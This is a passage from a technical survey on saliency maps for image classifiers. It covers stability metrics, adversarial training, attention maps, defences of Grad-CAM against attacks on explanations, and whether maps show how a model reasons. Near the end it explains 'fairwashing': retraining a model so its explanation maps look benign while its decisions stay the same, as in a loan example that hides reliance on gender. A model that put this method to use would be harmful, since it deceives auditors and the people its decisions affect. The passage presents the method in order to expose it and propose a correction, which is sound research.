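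| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input-gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activations during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations added afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

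The high learning rate worked about as well as the penalty without the extra computation. On ResNet-50 it also reduced the sensitivity of Grad-CAM from 0.22 to 0.05 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.10 to 0.05. A stability score can be misleading on its own. The ResNet-50 with the most stable maps (last row) had an accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, where a high learning rate reduced a ResNet-18's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, while adversarial training reduced it to 0.18. The Imagenette baseline may also exaggerate the benefit, since its learning rate for ResNet-50 was a hundred times lower, chosen so that every competing method could train.

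The attack was also weak. It ran for only ten steps, while Dombrowski's experiments used up to 1,500. The maps were computed for the log probability, and softmax gives this some curvature even inside a linear region. The attack therefore had a gradient to follow without replacing ReLU, but that gradient contains no information about where units switch on or off. In ReLU networks, a stronger attack could find much larger changes.

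### Attention maps

Saliency maps for transformers can also be made from attention weights, which softmax makes add up to one. If the weights are spread almost evenly, an attacker can barely change them, but the map also shows almost nothing. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that the weights can change less when their minimum possible entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is higher.

High learning rates concentrate the attention, so the maps can change more. On ViT-B/16, the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers, rose from 0.12 to 0.35 at the higher learning rate. The sensitivity of the average attention map rose from 0.03 to 0.11, while that of the last layer's map stayed at 0.14. At the low learning rate, the average entropy was 5.26, against a maximum of 5.27, so the maps were stable largely because they were almost uniform.

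Mehrpanah and colleagues then replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one. In this network, a high learning rate made three of five attention maps more stable, with Rollout's sensitivity falling from 0.29 to 0.17. One map did not change, and the sensitivity of the one that also uses gradients rose from 0.73 to 1.01. Even with the high learning rate, four of the five were less stable than in the ordinary softmax network with a low learning rate. The experiment supports the explanation about softmax, but it doesn't offer a practical way to stabilise attention maps.

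### Adversarial training and a smoothing layer

Adversarial training also makes a network respond more smoothly near its training images. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing layer. The layer blurs each channel $A$ of an early feature map with a Gaussian filter $G$, mixes the blurred channels using learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

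$$A \;\mapsto\; A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G(A)\big)$$

The experiments used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. On all three datasets, adversarial training made the saliency maps change less when random noise was added to an image without changing its predicted class. The smoothing layer reduced the change further, most clearly on Imagenette.

Their second measure, relative output stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the logits:

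$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x) - M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|S(x) - S(x')\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. A high score means the map changes a lot between images with similar outputs, so a lower score is better.

| Dataset and map | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With smoothing layer |
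|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, input-gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, input-gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, input-gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made this score worse in every case. The smoothing layer reversed part of this effect, but only a twentieth of it for the input-gradient on CIFAR-10, and its scores never matched those of ordinary training. However, a second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would be better than ordinary training. On Imagenette, a plain averaging filter (2.52) did better than the Gaussian one (5.03).

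Some of the apparent harm may come from the formula. Adversarial training makes the logits less sensitive, which shrinks the formula's denominator. If a map changes half as much as before but the logits change only a quarter as much, the score doubles. Adversarial training also leaves more pixels with saliency values near zero, where a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change.

Accuracy on Imagenette fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with the smoothing layer. In the pixel-removal test ROAD, these networks' input-gradient maps were about as faithful as those of ordinary networks on Fashion-MNIST and more faithful on the other two datasets. But Song and colleagues found that ROAD gives blurred maps better scores, which could favour a network with a smoothing layer.

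Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate input-gradient maps of 20 images on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the smoothing layer. The ratings for trust were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. Shown the three maps side by side, 58% of the students found the one from the smoothed network easiest to understand. The students did not rate how much a map changed between similar images, so their answers measure how convincing the maps looked rather than how stable or faithful they were.

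### Defending Grad-CAM against attacks

An attack on the explanation is a harsher test than random noise. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) tested nine defences for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 with ResNet20, a small network with an accuracy of at least 91.57% before any defence. Their attacks ran for 500 steps, could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and had full access to the defended network. Some changed the map, some the prediction, and some both. On the undefended network, an attack that aimed for a wrong class and a square-shaped map reduced accuracy to zero and produced a map close to the square for 99.3% of images. Seven people's judgements determined what counted as close.

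Three of the defences were ordinary adversarial training methods, which ignore the map. Hahnemann and colleagues also extended each of them to protect the map. The simplest extension minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x), y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(M_\theta(\tilde x),\, M_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$$

where CE is the usual classification loss, $\tilde x$ the attacked image, $\theta_0$ the original network and $d$ a distance between maps. An earlier defence had compared the attacked map with the same network's map of the clean image, a difference that training can eliminate by giving every image the same map. Comparing with the original network's map rules this out. It has a drawback of its own, though. Piland's experiments showed that fine-tuning can make Grad-CAM display a chosen pattern while predictions stay accurate, so a map that training has pushed towards a target is weaker evidence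 of what the network relies on.

Ordinary adversarial training was very effective against attacks on the explanation and outperformed defences designed for that purpose. It also worked against types of attack and target maps that the defender had not anticipated. Training took 91 to 96 seconds, compared with about 600 for the extended versions. Against attacks on the prediction alone, all three ordinary methods kept accuracy above 40%, while two earlier defences that train on milder perturbations instead of real attacks stayed below 10%.

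All existing defences reduced accuracy on clean images by 5 to 22 percentage points. Hahnemann and colleagues used a small network and 32 by 32 pixel images because attacking the maps during training takes so much computation. They expect the results to hold for larger networks but have not tested this.

### What stability metrics measure

These studies improve stability by changing the network, which raises the question of whether a stability score describes the saliency method or the network. *Rethinking Robustness*, which objects that common metrics mix the two, compares the map of $x$ only with the maps of images $\tilde x$ that satisfy

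$$|S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde x)| \le a \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - \tilde x\|_2 \le r$$

for the predicted class $c$. A generative network, trained separately for each image, produces these similar images, and the new metric is the average distance between their maps and the original.

The experiments compared well-trained classifiers with deliberately undertrained ones on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, the well-trained classifier had an accuracy of 83.9% and the undertrained one 56.9%. A common sensitivity metric ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 classifier but fourth for the undertrained one. The new metric ranked the methods in the same order for both.

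The changing order supports the objection to existing metrics, but the consistent order is weaker evidence for the new one. The new metric is defined using the raw distance between maps, so a method whose scores are always small will look stable on any network. The requirement of similar outputs was also loose, since the published examples allow the logit to change by up to 5. A change of 5 multiplies or divides the odds of the predicted class by about 150 if the other logits stay the same.

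The objection matters most to someone choosing between saliency methods. A metric that excluded the network entirely would not capture the effect of a high learning rate or adversarial training, which stabilize the maps by making the network smoother. A doctor who reads the maps of one classifier would find an unstable map equally hard to use whether the network or the saliency method caused the instability.

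## Why adversarially trained classifiers have clearer gradients

Adversarial training is meant to protect a classifier's predictions, but it also changes the classifier's saliency maps, even though its loss function doesn't refer to them. The input-gradient of an ordinary classifier usually looks like random noise, while that of an adversarially trained one often traces the object's outline and leaves most of the background dark. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, credit Tsipras and colleagues with this observation. Other ways of making a network robust, such as penalising its input-gradient, have the same effect.

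### Measuring a clear gradient

A map can be sparse, meaning that a few pixels hold most of the saliency, without resembling the image. Researchers therefore measure sparsity and resemblance separately.

Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same saliency and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all of it. Adversarial training raised the index for the input-gradient from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette. The rise on Imagenette may be small because the training there used much weaker attacks, which could change a pixel by up to 1/255 instead of 0.1.

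Another measure is Hoyer sparsity. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|g\|_2$ the Euclidean length. It is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one differs from zero. In the two-pixel network, the gradient $(0.6, -2.2)$ of A minus B scores 0.45. Multiplying a gradient by a constant changes neither index, which is useful because adversarial training also shrinks gradients as a whole.

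Resemblance is harder to measure. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) relied on its authors' opinion of which maps were most coherent. For skin-lesion classifiers trained against $L_2$ perturbations, the gradients followed the lesions best when the perturbations had lengths of 4 and 7, and noise began to return at 9. *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) proposed a less subjective measure, how accurately a classifier can recognise the gradient maps.

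### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann and colleagues start with a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The shortest perturbation that changes the class runs straight along $w$, and its length is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the weights. For a given image, the only way to move the boundary further away is to turn $w$ towards the image or its negative. Since $w$ is also the input-gradient, a more robust linear classifier has a saliency map that looks more like the image. For any classifier with score $S$, Etmann and colleagues define the alignment as

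$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|_2}$$

which equals $\rho(x)$ in the linear case.

Bias terms weaken this link. In 2019 Etmann and colleagues proved the same decomposition of a ReLU network's logit that Srinivas and Fleuret used for FullGrad, but they used it to study robustness. Let $g$ be the gradient of the difference between the top two logits, and $\beta$ the sum of that difference's bias-gradients. Within one linear region, the distance to the boundary satisfies

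$$\rho(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g + \beta|}{\|g\|_2} \le \alpha(x) + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|_2}$$

where $\alpha$ now refers to the logit difference. If $\beta$ is large, a network can be robust without being aligned, or aligned without being robust. In the two-pixel network at $(1, 0.5)$, the pixel terms of A minus B sum to −0.5 and the bias terms to 0.7. The distance to the boundary is 0.09, while the alignment is 0.22. The product of image and gradient is negative here, so the gradient points partly away from the image, but the absolute value in the definition hides this.

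Etmann and colleagues tested the idea by training networks with penalties of different strengths on the gradient of the loss. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the bias terms began to make up a large part of the logit difference.

The relation is much weaker for individual images. Distance and alignment were closely correlated across MNIST digits, but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The product of image and gradient was centred on roughly zero for the ImageNet photographs, so the higher median alignment of the robust networks reflects a wider spread in both directions. Etmann and colleagues attribute the weak link to the non-linearity that any accurate ImageNet classifier needs. Their explanation therefore accounts for a trend across networks, but a user can't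 use it to determine whether a particular photograph's gradient is clear because the network classifies that photograph robustly.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) extend the linear argument in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They require that $|\beta|/\|g\|_2$ never exceed a limit $\lambda$. The distance to the boundary is then at most $\|x\|_2 + \lambda$, and a linear model reaches this maximum only if $g$ is parallel to the image $x$. They also prove that if the size of gradients and constants is limited, the network with the lowest training loss has $g$ parallel to $x$ for every training image $x$. The proof requires a network flexible enough to change its loss on one image independently of the others.

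In such a network, the gradient of every logit is a multiple of the training image, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" would both be copies of the photograph, background included. With perfect alignment, then, a map would not show which part of the image mattered. Real networks are far from this extreme, and Walker and colleagues found that augmenting the training data reduced alignment on a subset of MNIST.

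### Robustness off the data manifold

Most arrays of pixel values look like static. Photographs are a tiny fraction of them, and researchers commonly assume that they lie on a smooth, curved surface of much lower dimension than the space of all arrays, called the data manifold. A small step along the manifold from one photograph produces another plausible photograph, such as one with slightly different lighting, while a step off the manifold adds something no photograph would contain, such as faint static.

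Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split the gradient at an image into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. If $u$ is small random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ is its perpendicular part, a first-order approximation gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \;\approx\; \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}$$

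The left side measures how strongly the network responds to off-manifold noise, and the right side is the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. A network that does not respond to off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient that lies along the manifold, so moving an image in the direction of the gradient changes it in ways that real photographs differ from one another.

This result is close to a restatement, so the explanation depends mostly on why robust training would reduce the off-manifold part in particular. A penalty on the gradient applies equally to both parts, but the classification loss depends only on the training images, which lie on the manifold. Shrinking the part of the gradient along the manifold therefore makes the classes harder to separate, while shrinking the perpendicular part doesn't increase the classification loss.

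The two-pixel network shows how much this can change a map. Suppose every real image is a darker or brighter version of $(1, 0.5)$, so the manifold is a straight line. The gradient of A minus B is $(0.6, -2.2)$, and 96% of its squared length lies off the line. Removing that part leaves $(-0.4, -0.2)$. The logit difference stays the same for every image on the line in the same linear region. At $(1, 0.5)$, though, the boundary is now 0.45 away instead of 0.09, and the map, which used to favour the second pixel, is now proportional to the image.

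Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the class, from the distractor, which is everything else, such as a background that is equally common for all classes. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier contains only signal, since changing the distractor does not change the probability of any class. They hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they have this property. In datasets where the background does reveal something about the class, the whole image is signal, so there is no distractor to separate out.

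For the experiments, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths, and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The ordinary networks reacted more to noise off the manifold than to noise along it. As the strength of the robust training increased, the networks passed through three regimes:

| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Input-gradient |
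|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Moderate | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weak | Moderate | High | Clearest |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weak | Falls steeply | Less clear again |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes classifier, the best classifier possible given the data. The decline at the end resembles the noise that returned in the skin-lesion maps after training with the largest perturbations.

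Srinivas and colleagues measured clarity by comparing each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. Such a model estimates $\nabla \log p(x \mid y)$, the direction in which an image becomes more typical of class $y$. This is an imperfect standard. The gradient of the best classifier's log probability is

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x)$$

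and the subtraction removes whatever the classes have in common. The diffusion model's gradient still contains the distractor, so resembling it doesn't show that a classifier's gradient has left the distractor out.

Srinivas and colleagues tested that claim more directly in a separate experiment. They added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor and put noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence because it measures the network's output and doesn't depend on how a map looks. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, but later work has adopted the account. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for instance,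 cites it as a reason to measure distances between images with adversarially trained networks.

### A penalty on the sum of the gradient

Neither of these explanations predicts sparsity. For example, a gradient parallel to a bright photograph would have few values near zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces sparsity to the norm that limits the size of the attacker's perturbations.

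For a linear classifier with weights $w$, an attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Training against such attacks therefore penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker's limit is on Euclidean length, the penalty falls on $\|w\|_2$ instead. These penalties lead to different maps. Suppose a linear score must equal 1 for the image $(1, 0.5)$. The weights with the smallest $\|w\|_1$ are $(1, 0)$, which use only the brighter pixel because a unit of weight there raises the score twice as much. The weights with the smallest $\|w\|_2$ are $(0.8, 0.4)$, which are proportional to the image and so perfectly aligned in Etmann's sense.

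Lunk and colleagues extend this argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their training objective adds two penalties to the classification loss. One, with weight $\epsilon$, measures how far an attacker could push the outputs in the wrong direction, and the other, with weight $\lambda$, is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. As the number of training images $n$ and the number of hidden units $m$ grow, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all such classifiers, it is one that minimises

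$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,p(x)\,dx + a\,C(f)$$

Here $p$ is the density of the images, $a$ is the limit of $\lambda/\epsilon$, and $C(f)$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network of any width can compute $f$. Strictly, the proof guarantees this limit for a subsequence of the trained networks. It rests on these assumptions:

- The loss changes at a bounded rate, and classifiers that give every image a similar, extreme score do measurably worse than the best one.
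- Each class has a continuous density, and images occur with positive density everywhere in the region considered.
- Some function with finite $C(f)$ achieves the lowest possible loss.
- Both $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero, at the same rate as each other but more slowly than $\log^{3/2}(n)/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$.

The second assumption conflicts with the manifold explanation, in which almost every array of pixels has zero density. Both accounts could be roughly right about real networks, but one can't simply combine their theorems. The objective also matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions. The theorem establishes a penalty on the average gradient, but it doesn't show that the gradient at any given image is sparse. That inference relies on the behaviour of linear models, where such penalties are known to favour sparse weights.

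In the experiment closest to the theorem, Lunk and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer sparsity of the input-gradient was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. The gradients became more concentrated, but a score of 0.20 alone doesn't show that a map is clear, because 3,072 independent Gaussian random numbers, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, would score about 0.21.

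In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training against perturbations bounded in the maximum norm raised the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients, and larger bounds raised it more. Training against perturbations of bounded Euclidean length also made the network robust, but sparsity fell slightly. The theory predicts this difference, which shows that robustness alone does not make gradients sparser. The trend with the maximum norm also appeared in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, well outside the theorem's scope. Very few of that network's gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were extremely close to it.

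### A comparison of twelve networks

If adversarial training mainly changed which parts of an image a network uses, every reasonable saliency method should show the change. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi et al., 2022) tested nine methods on twelve ImageNet networks. Ten were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures, and the other two were ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

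The table gives two scores for the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50, on 2,000 images that both classified correctly. The pointing score is the percentage of images for which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the box that people drew around the object. The box score is the percentage for which a box derived from the map has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the hand-drawn box. Extremal Perturbation searches for the regions of given sizes that matter most to the class score.

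| Method | Pointing, ordinary | Pointing, robust | Box, ordinary | Box, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient | 64.5 | 86.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.3 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 51.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 92.0 | 92.0 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| RISE | 93.2 | 92.1 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| LIME | 81.1 | 78.8 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.3 | 90.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

Across the architectures, the robust networks did significantly better with gradient-based methods. Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference for Grad-CAM-type methods or methods that perturb the image. RISE is a partial exception, because its box score rose in all five architectures. However, the researchers tuned its masks separately for each network, which may account for some of the gain.

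These results suggest that the ordinary ResNet-50 already relied on the object and that its input-gradient showed this poorly. The pointing score has little room to improve above 90%, so a moderate shift towards the object could have gone unnoticed. Both scores also have the usual weakness of comparisons with human annotations.

Deletion and insertion scores can't show whether robust networks have better saliency maps than ordinary ones. The robust networks did better on deletion and the ordinary ones on insertion, whatever the method. Both scores tended to rise with the classifier's confidence, which averaged 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. A less confident classifier starts with a lower class probability, so the area under its deletion curve is smaller even if the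 map is no better.

The robust ResNet-50 had clearer gradients than the ordinary one but lower accuracy, at 56.3% compared with 76.2%. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images avoided this loss. One of the two networks trained this way had an accuracy of 77.3% and an input-gradient pointing score of 75.6, an improvement about half as large as the robust network's.

### What to expect from FullGrad

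The 2022 comparison did not include FullGrad, and no published study appears to have compared FullGrad maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The following explanation is therefore an inference from the formula.

FullGrad should benefit less from adversarial training than the input-gradient does. Adding up so many mostly coarse grids probably already removes much of the noise that adversarial training would. FullGrad also rescales every grid, so a uniform reduction in gradient size would not change the map.

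Adversarial training will probably improve FullGrad maps modestly, mostly in fine detail, even though Grad-CAM showed no change. Grad-CAM averages over positions, which cancels local noise, whereas FullGrad keeps the derivative at every position and in every convolutional layer. If adversarial training makes the derivatives sparser in the early layers too, the background of those grids would become darker. Computing FullGrad maps for the networks in the 2022 comparison and scoring them in the same way would test this prediction.

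### Better features or a reshaped gradient?

*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020) attributes to Tsipras and colleagues the explanation that a network can withstand adversarial perturbations only by relying on features that the perturbations leave intact. People are insensitive to the same perturbations, so the network uses features that people recognise. If this is right, the saliency map is clearer because the network's reasoning has become more like a person's.

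The experiment with the letter "A" and the use of robust classifiers in image generation both support this reading. Changing an image along a robust classifier's gradient towards a class tends to add visible features of that class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses adversarially trained classifiers to guide a generator for this reason. An ordinary classifier's gradient is much less useful for guiding a generator.

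Noack and colleagues tested whether clearer gradients also make a network more robust, by training networks to have gradients that matched clear saliency maps. This improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 more than penalizing the size of the gradients did. But the target maps came from an adversarially trained network, so the new networks may have copied some of its robustness. Smoothing the target maps with SmoothGrad improved robustness further, which Noack and colleagues take as evidence that more than copying was involved.

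On the other reading, adversarial training changes the gradient without making it a better account of the decision. The two-pixel example shows that this is possible, since removing the off-manifold part of the gradient transformed the map but left the output for every realistic image unchanged. Clear maps for the wrong class are another reason for suspicion. Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. Here too, the adversarially trained networks produced sparser and more structured maps than the ordinary network's noisy ones. This was only one photograph, and a map for "goldfish" may legitimately show which parts of the bird count against that class. Still, the clarity of such a map is not evidence that it shows the reason for the prediction.

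Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different comparisons. Robust networks respond less to irrelevant changes in the image, and their clearer gradients correctly reflect this. The ordinary network's noisy gradient is also correct, because it shows the sensitivity that adversarial attacks exploit. A clear map from the robust ResNet-50 therefore doesn't show how the ordinary one classifies the same photograph, even when both predict the same class.

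## Whether a saliency map is evidence of how a model reasons

A classifier labels a photograph "wolf", and the saliency map is bright over the snow behind the animal. A person who concludes that the network chose "wolf" because of the snow is making an inference in several steps:

1. The map reflects the function that decides the class.
2. The network used the region that the map highlights.
3. What a person sees in that region, here snow, is what the network used.
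4. Therefore the network chose "wolf" because of the snow.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and a map can look convincing when any of them is false.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax ignores anything that all the logits have in common. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this fact to question whether a logit's map has much to do with the classification. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde S_c = S_c + g$. Then

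$$\tilde P_c = \frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{S_j}} = P_c, \qquad \nabla \tilde S_c = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

Adding the same function of the input to every logit of a softmax classifier leaves the probabilities and training loss unchanged for every image, but it can change the gradient of each logit arbitrarily. "Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability" lists FullGrad, which the same researchers had introduced the year before, among the methods that rely on single logits.

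In the two-pixel network, take $g(x) = -3x_1 + 3x_2$. Two more hidden units without biases are enough to compute it. At $(1, 0.5)$ the result is:

| Quantity | Original network | With $g$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits A and B | 2.0 and 1.8 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
| Probability of A | 55% | 55% |
| Input-gradient of A | (3, −1) | (0, 2) |
| FullGrad map for A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient of A minus B | (0.6, −2.2) | (0.6, −2.2) |

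The FullGrad map moves from one pixel to the other, although no one who saw only the probabilities could tell the two networks apart.

The last row doesn't change, because $g$ cancels in a logit difference, as it did in Piland's experiments. It also cancels in the gradient of the loss. But both gradients can still be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a fine ripple of height $\epsilon$ and frequency $m$ to the loss changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope for each pixel by $m\epsilon$. The same is true of a logit difference. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the slope can change by 10, while the ripple completes more than six waves within one step of an 8-bit pixel. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image would remove such a ripple, but it would not remove a smooth $g$ from the map of a single logit.

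### What a logit's gradient may describe instead

Nobody adds a $g$ to an ordinary network, and the gradients of ordinary networks do carry some information about where the object is. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why gradients have any structure when training leaves them so free. Their answer is that a classifier also contains an implicit model of what images look like. Define

$$p_\theta(x, y = c) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{Z}$$

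where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back softmax, so this reading is consistent with the classifier's predictions. If all classes are equally common, then $\nabla S_c(x) = \nabla \log p_\theta(x \mid y = c)$. On this reading a logit's gradient shows how to make the image more typical of the class, which isn't the same as showing what distinguishes the class from others.

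The split that applied to the diffusion model's gradient also separates the two here:

$$\nabla S_c = \nabla \log P_c + \nabla \log \sum_j \exp S_j$$

Only the first term on the right affects the choice of class, and adding $g$ changes only the second. For logit A in the two-pixel network, the split is $(3, -1) = (0.27, -0.99) + (2.73, -0.01)$. Of the first pixel's score of 3, 2.73 comes from the second term, which does not affect the choice between A and B.

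To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100 in four ways. Score matching pushes the implicit model towards the real distribution of images, and anti-score-matching pushes it away. A third network had a penalty on the size of its gradients. They then generated images by following each network's logit gradients uphill and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class:

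| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The networks with better implicit models of the images also had clearer gradients, and those gradients did better on a test that removes the least salient pixels and then measures accuracy. This result fits the hypothesis, but the networks trained with the gradient penalty did best at generating images, even though the penalty wasn't designed to make them model images. Both the penalty and score matching make a network smoother, so smoothness could account for much of the improvement.

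A second experiment casts more doubt on removal tests. Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to explain the ordinary one, and gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks scored better than the ordinary network's own. A map computed from one network can hardly reflect another network's reasoning more directly than that network's own gradient does, so the test probably gives higher scores to maps that follow the structure of the photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only with score-matched or penalised networks.

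### Retraining a network to change its maps

Even a map of a logit difference depends on how the network would respond to images it will never be given. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) exploit this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume the data manifold has $d$ dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixel values, $D$. Training determines the classifier's outputs on the manifold, and therefore the classifier's slope along the manifold, but not its slope in the other $D - d$ directions.

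There is a proof that, for any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target map, a second classifier exists that gives identical outputs on all real data and has an input-gradient close to the target. If the entries of both maps lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between them is at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the dimension of the manifold the data lie on and $D$ is the number of input values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so if they lay on a 30-dimensional manifold, the error would be below 0.01. The theorem applies to logit differences as well as to single logits, so using a difference does not prevent this manipulation.

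A simplified loan example shows how a model's gradient map can change while its decisions stay the same. A bank scores applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, and its gradient map shows those weights. If everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, the bank can include tax as a third input and add $1000 \times (0.4 \cdot \text{income} - \text{tax})$ to the score without changing any decision, because that quantity is zero for every real applicant. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes it look as if the bank considers only money.

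Anders and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to reproduce the originals' outputs while their saliency maps showed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the structural similarity between the maps and the target was around 0.8. A single manipulated network produced misleading maps with input-gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Anders and colleagues credit Heo and colleagues with an earlier experiment in which retraining moved the maps' brightest pixels and slightly reduced accuracy.

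The manipulated map still correctly describes the gradient of the classifier's function, since the bank's score really would change sharply if someone could change an applicant's tax without changing their income. But the person reading the map wanted to know about the decisions the bank makes. Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the map that points away from the data. In the loan example, this gives weights of about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.03 for both versions of the classifier, and the reliance on gender is visible again. For images, one has to estimate the data manifold first. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and Anders and colleagues describe it as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

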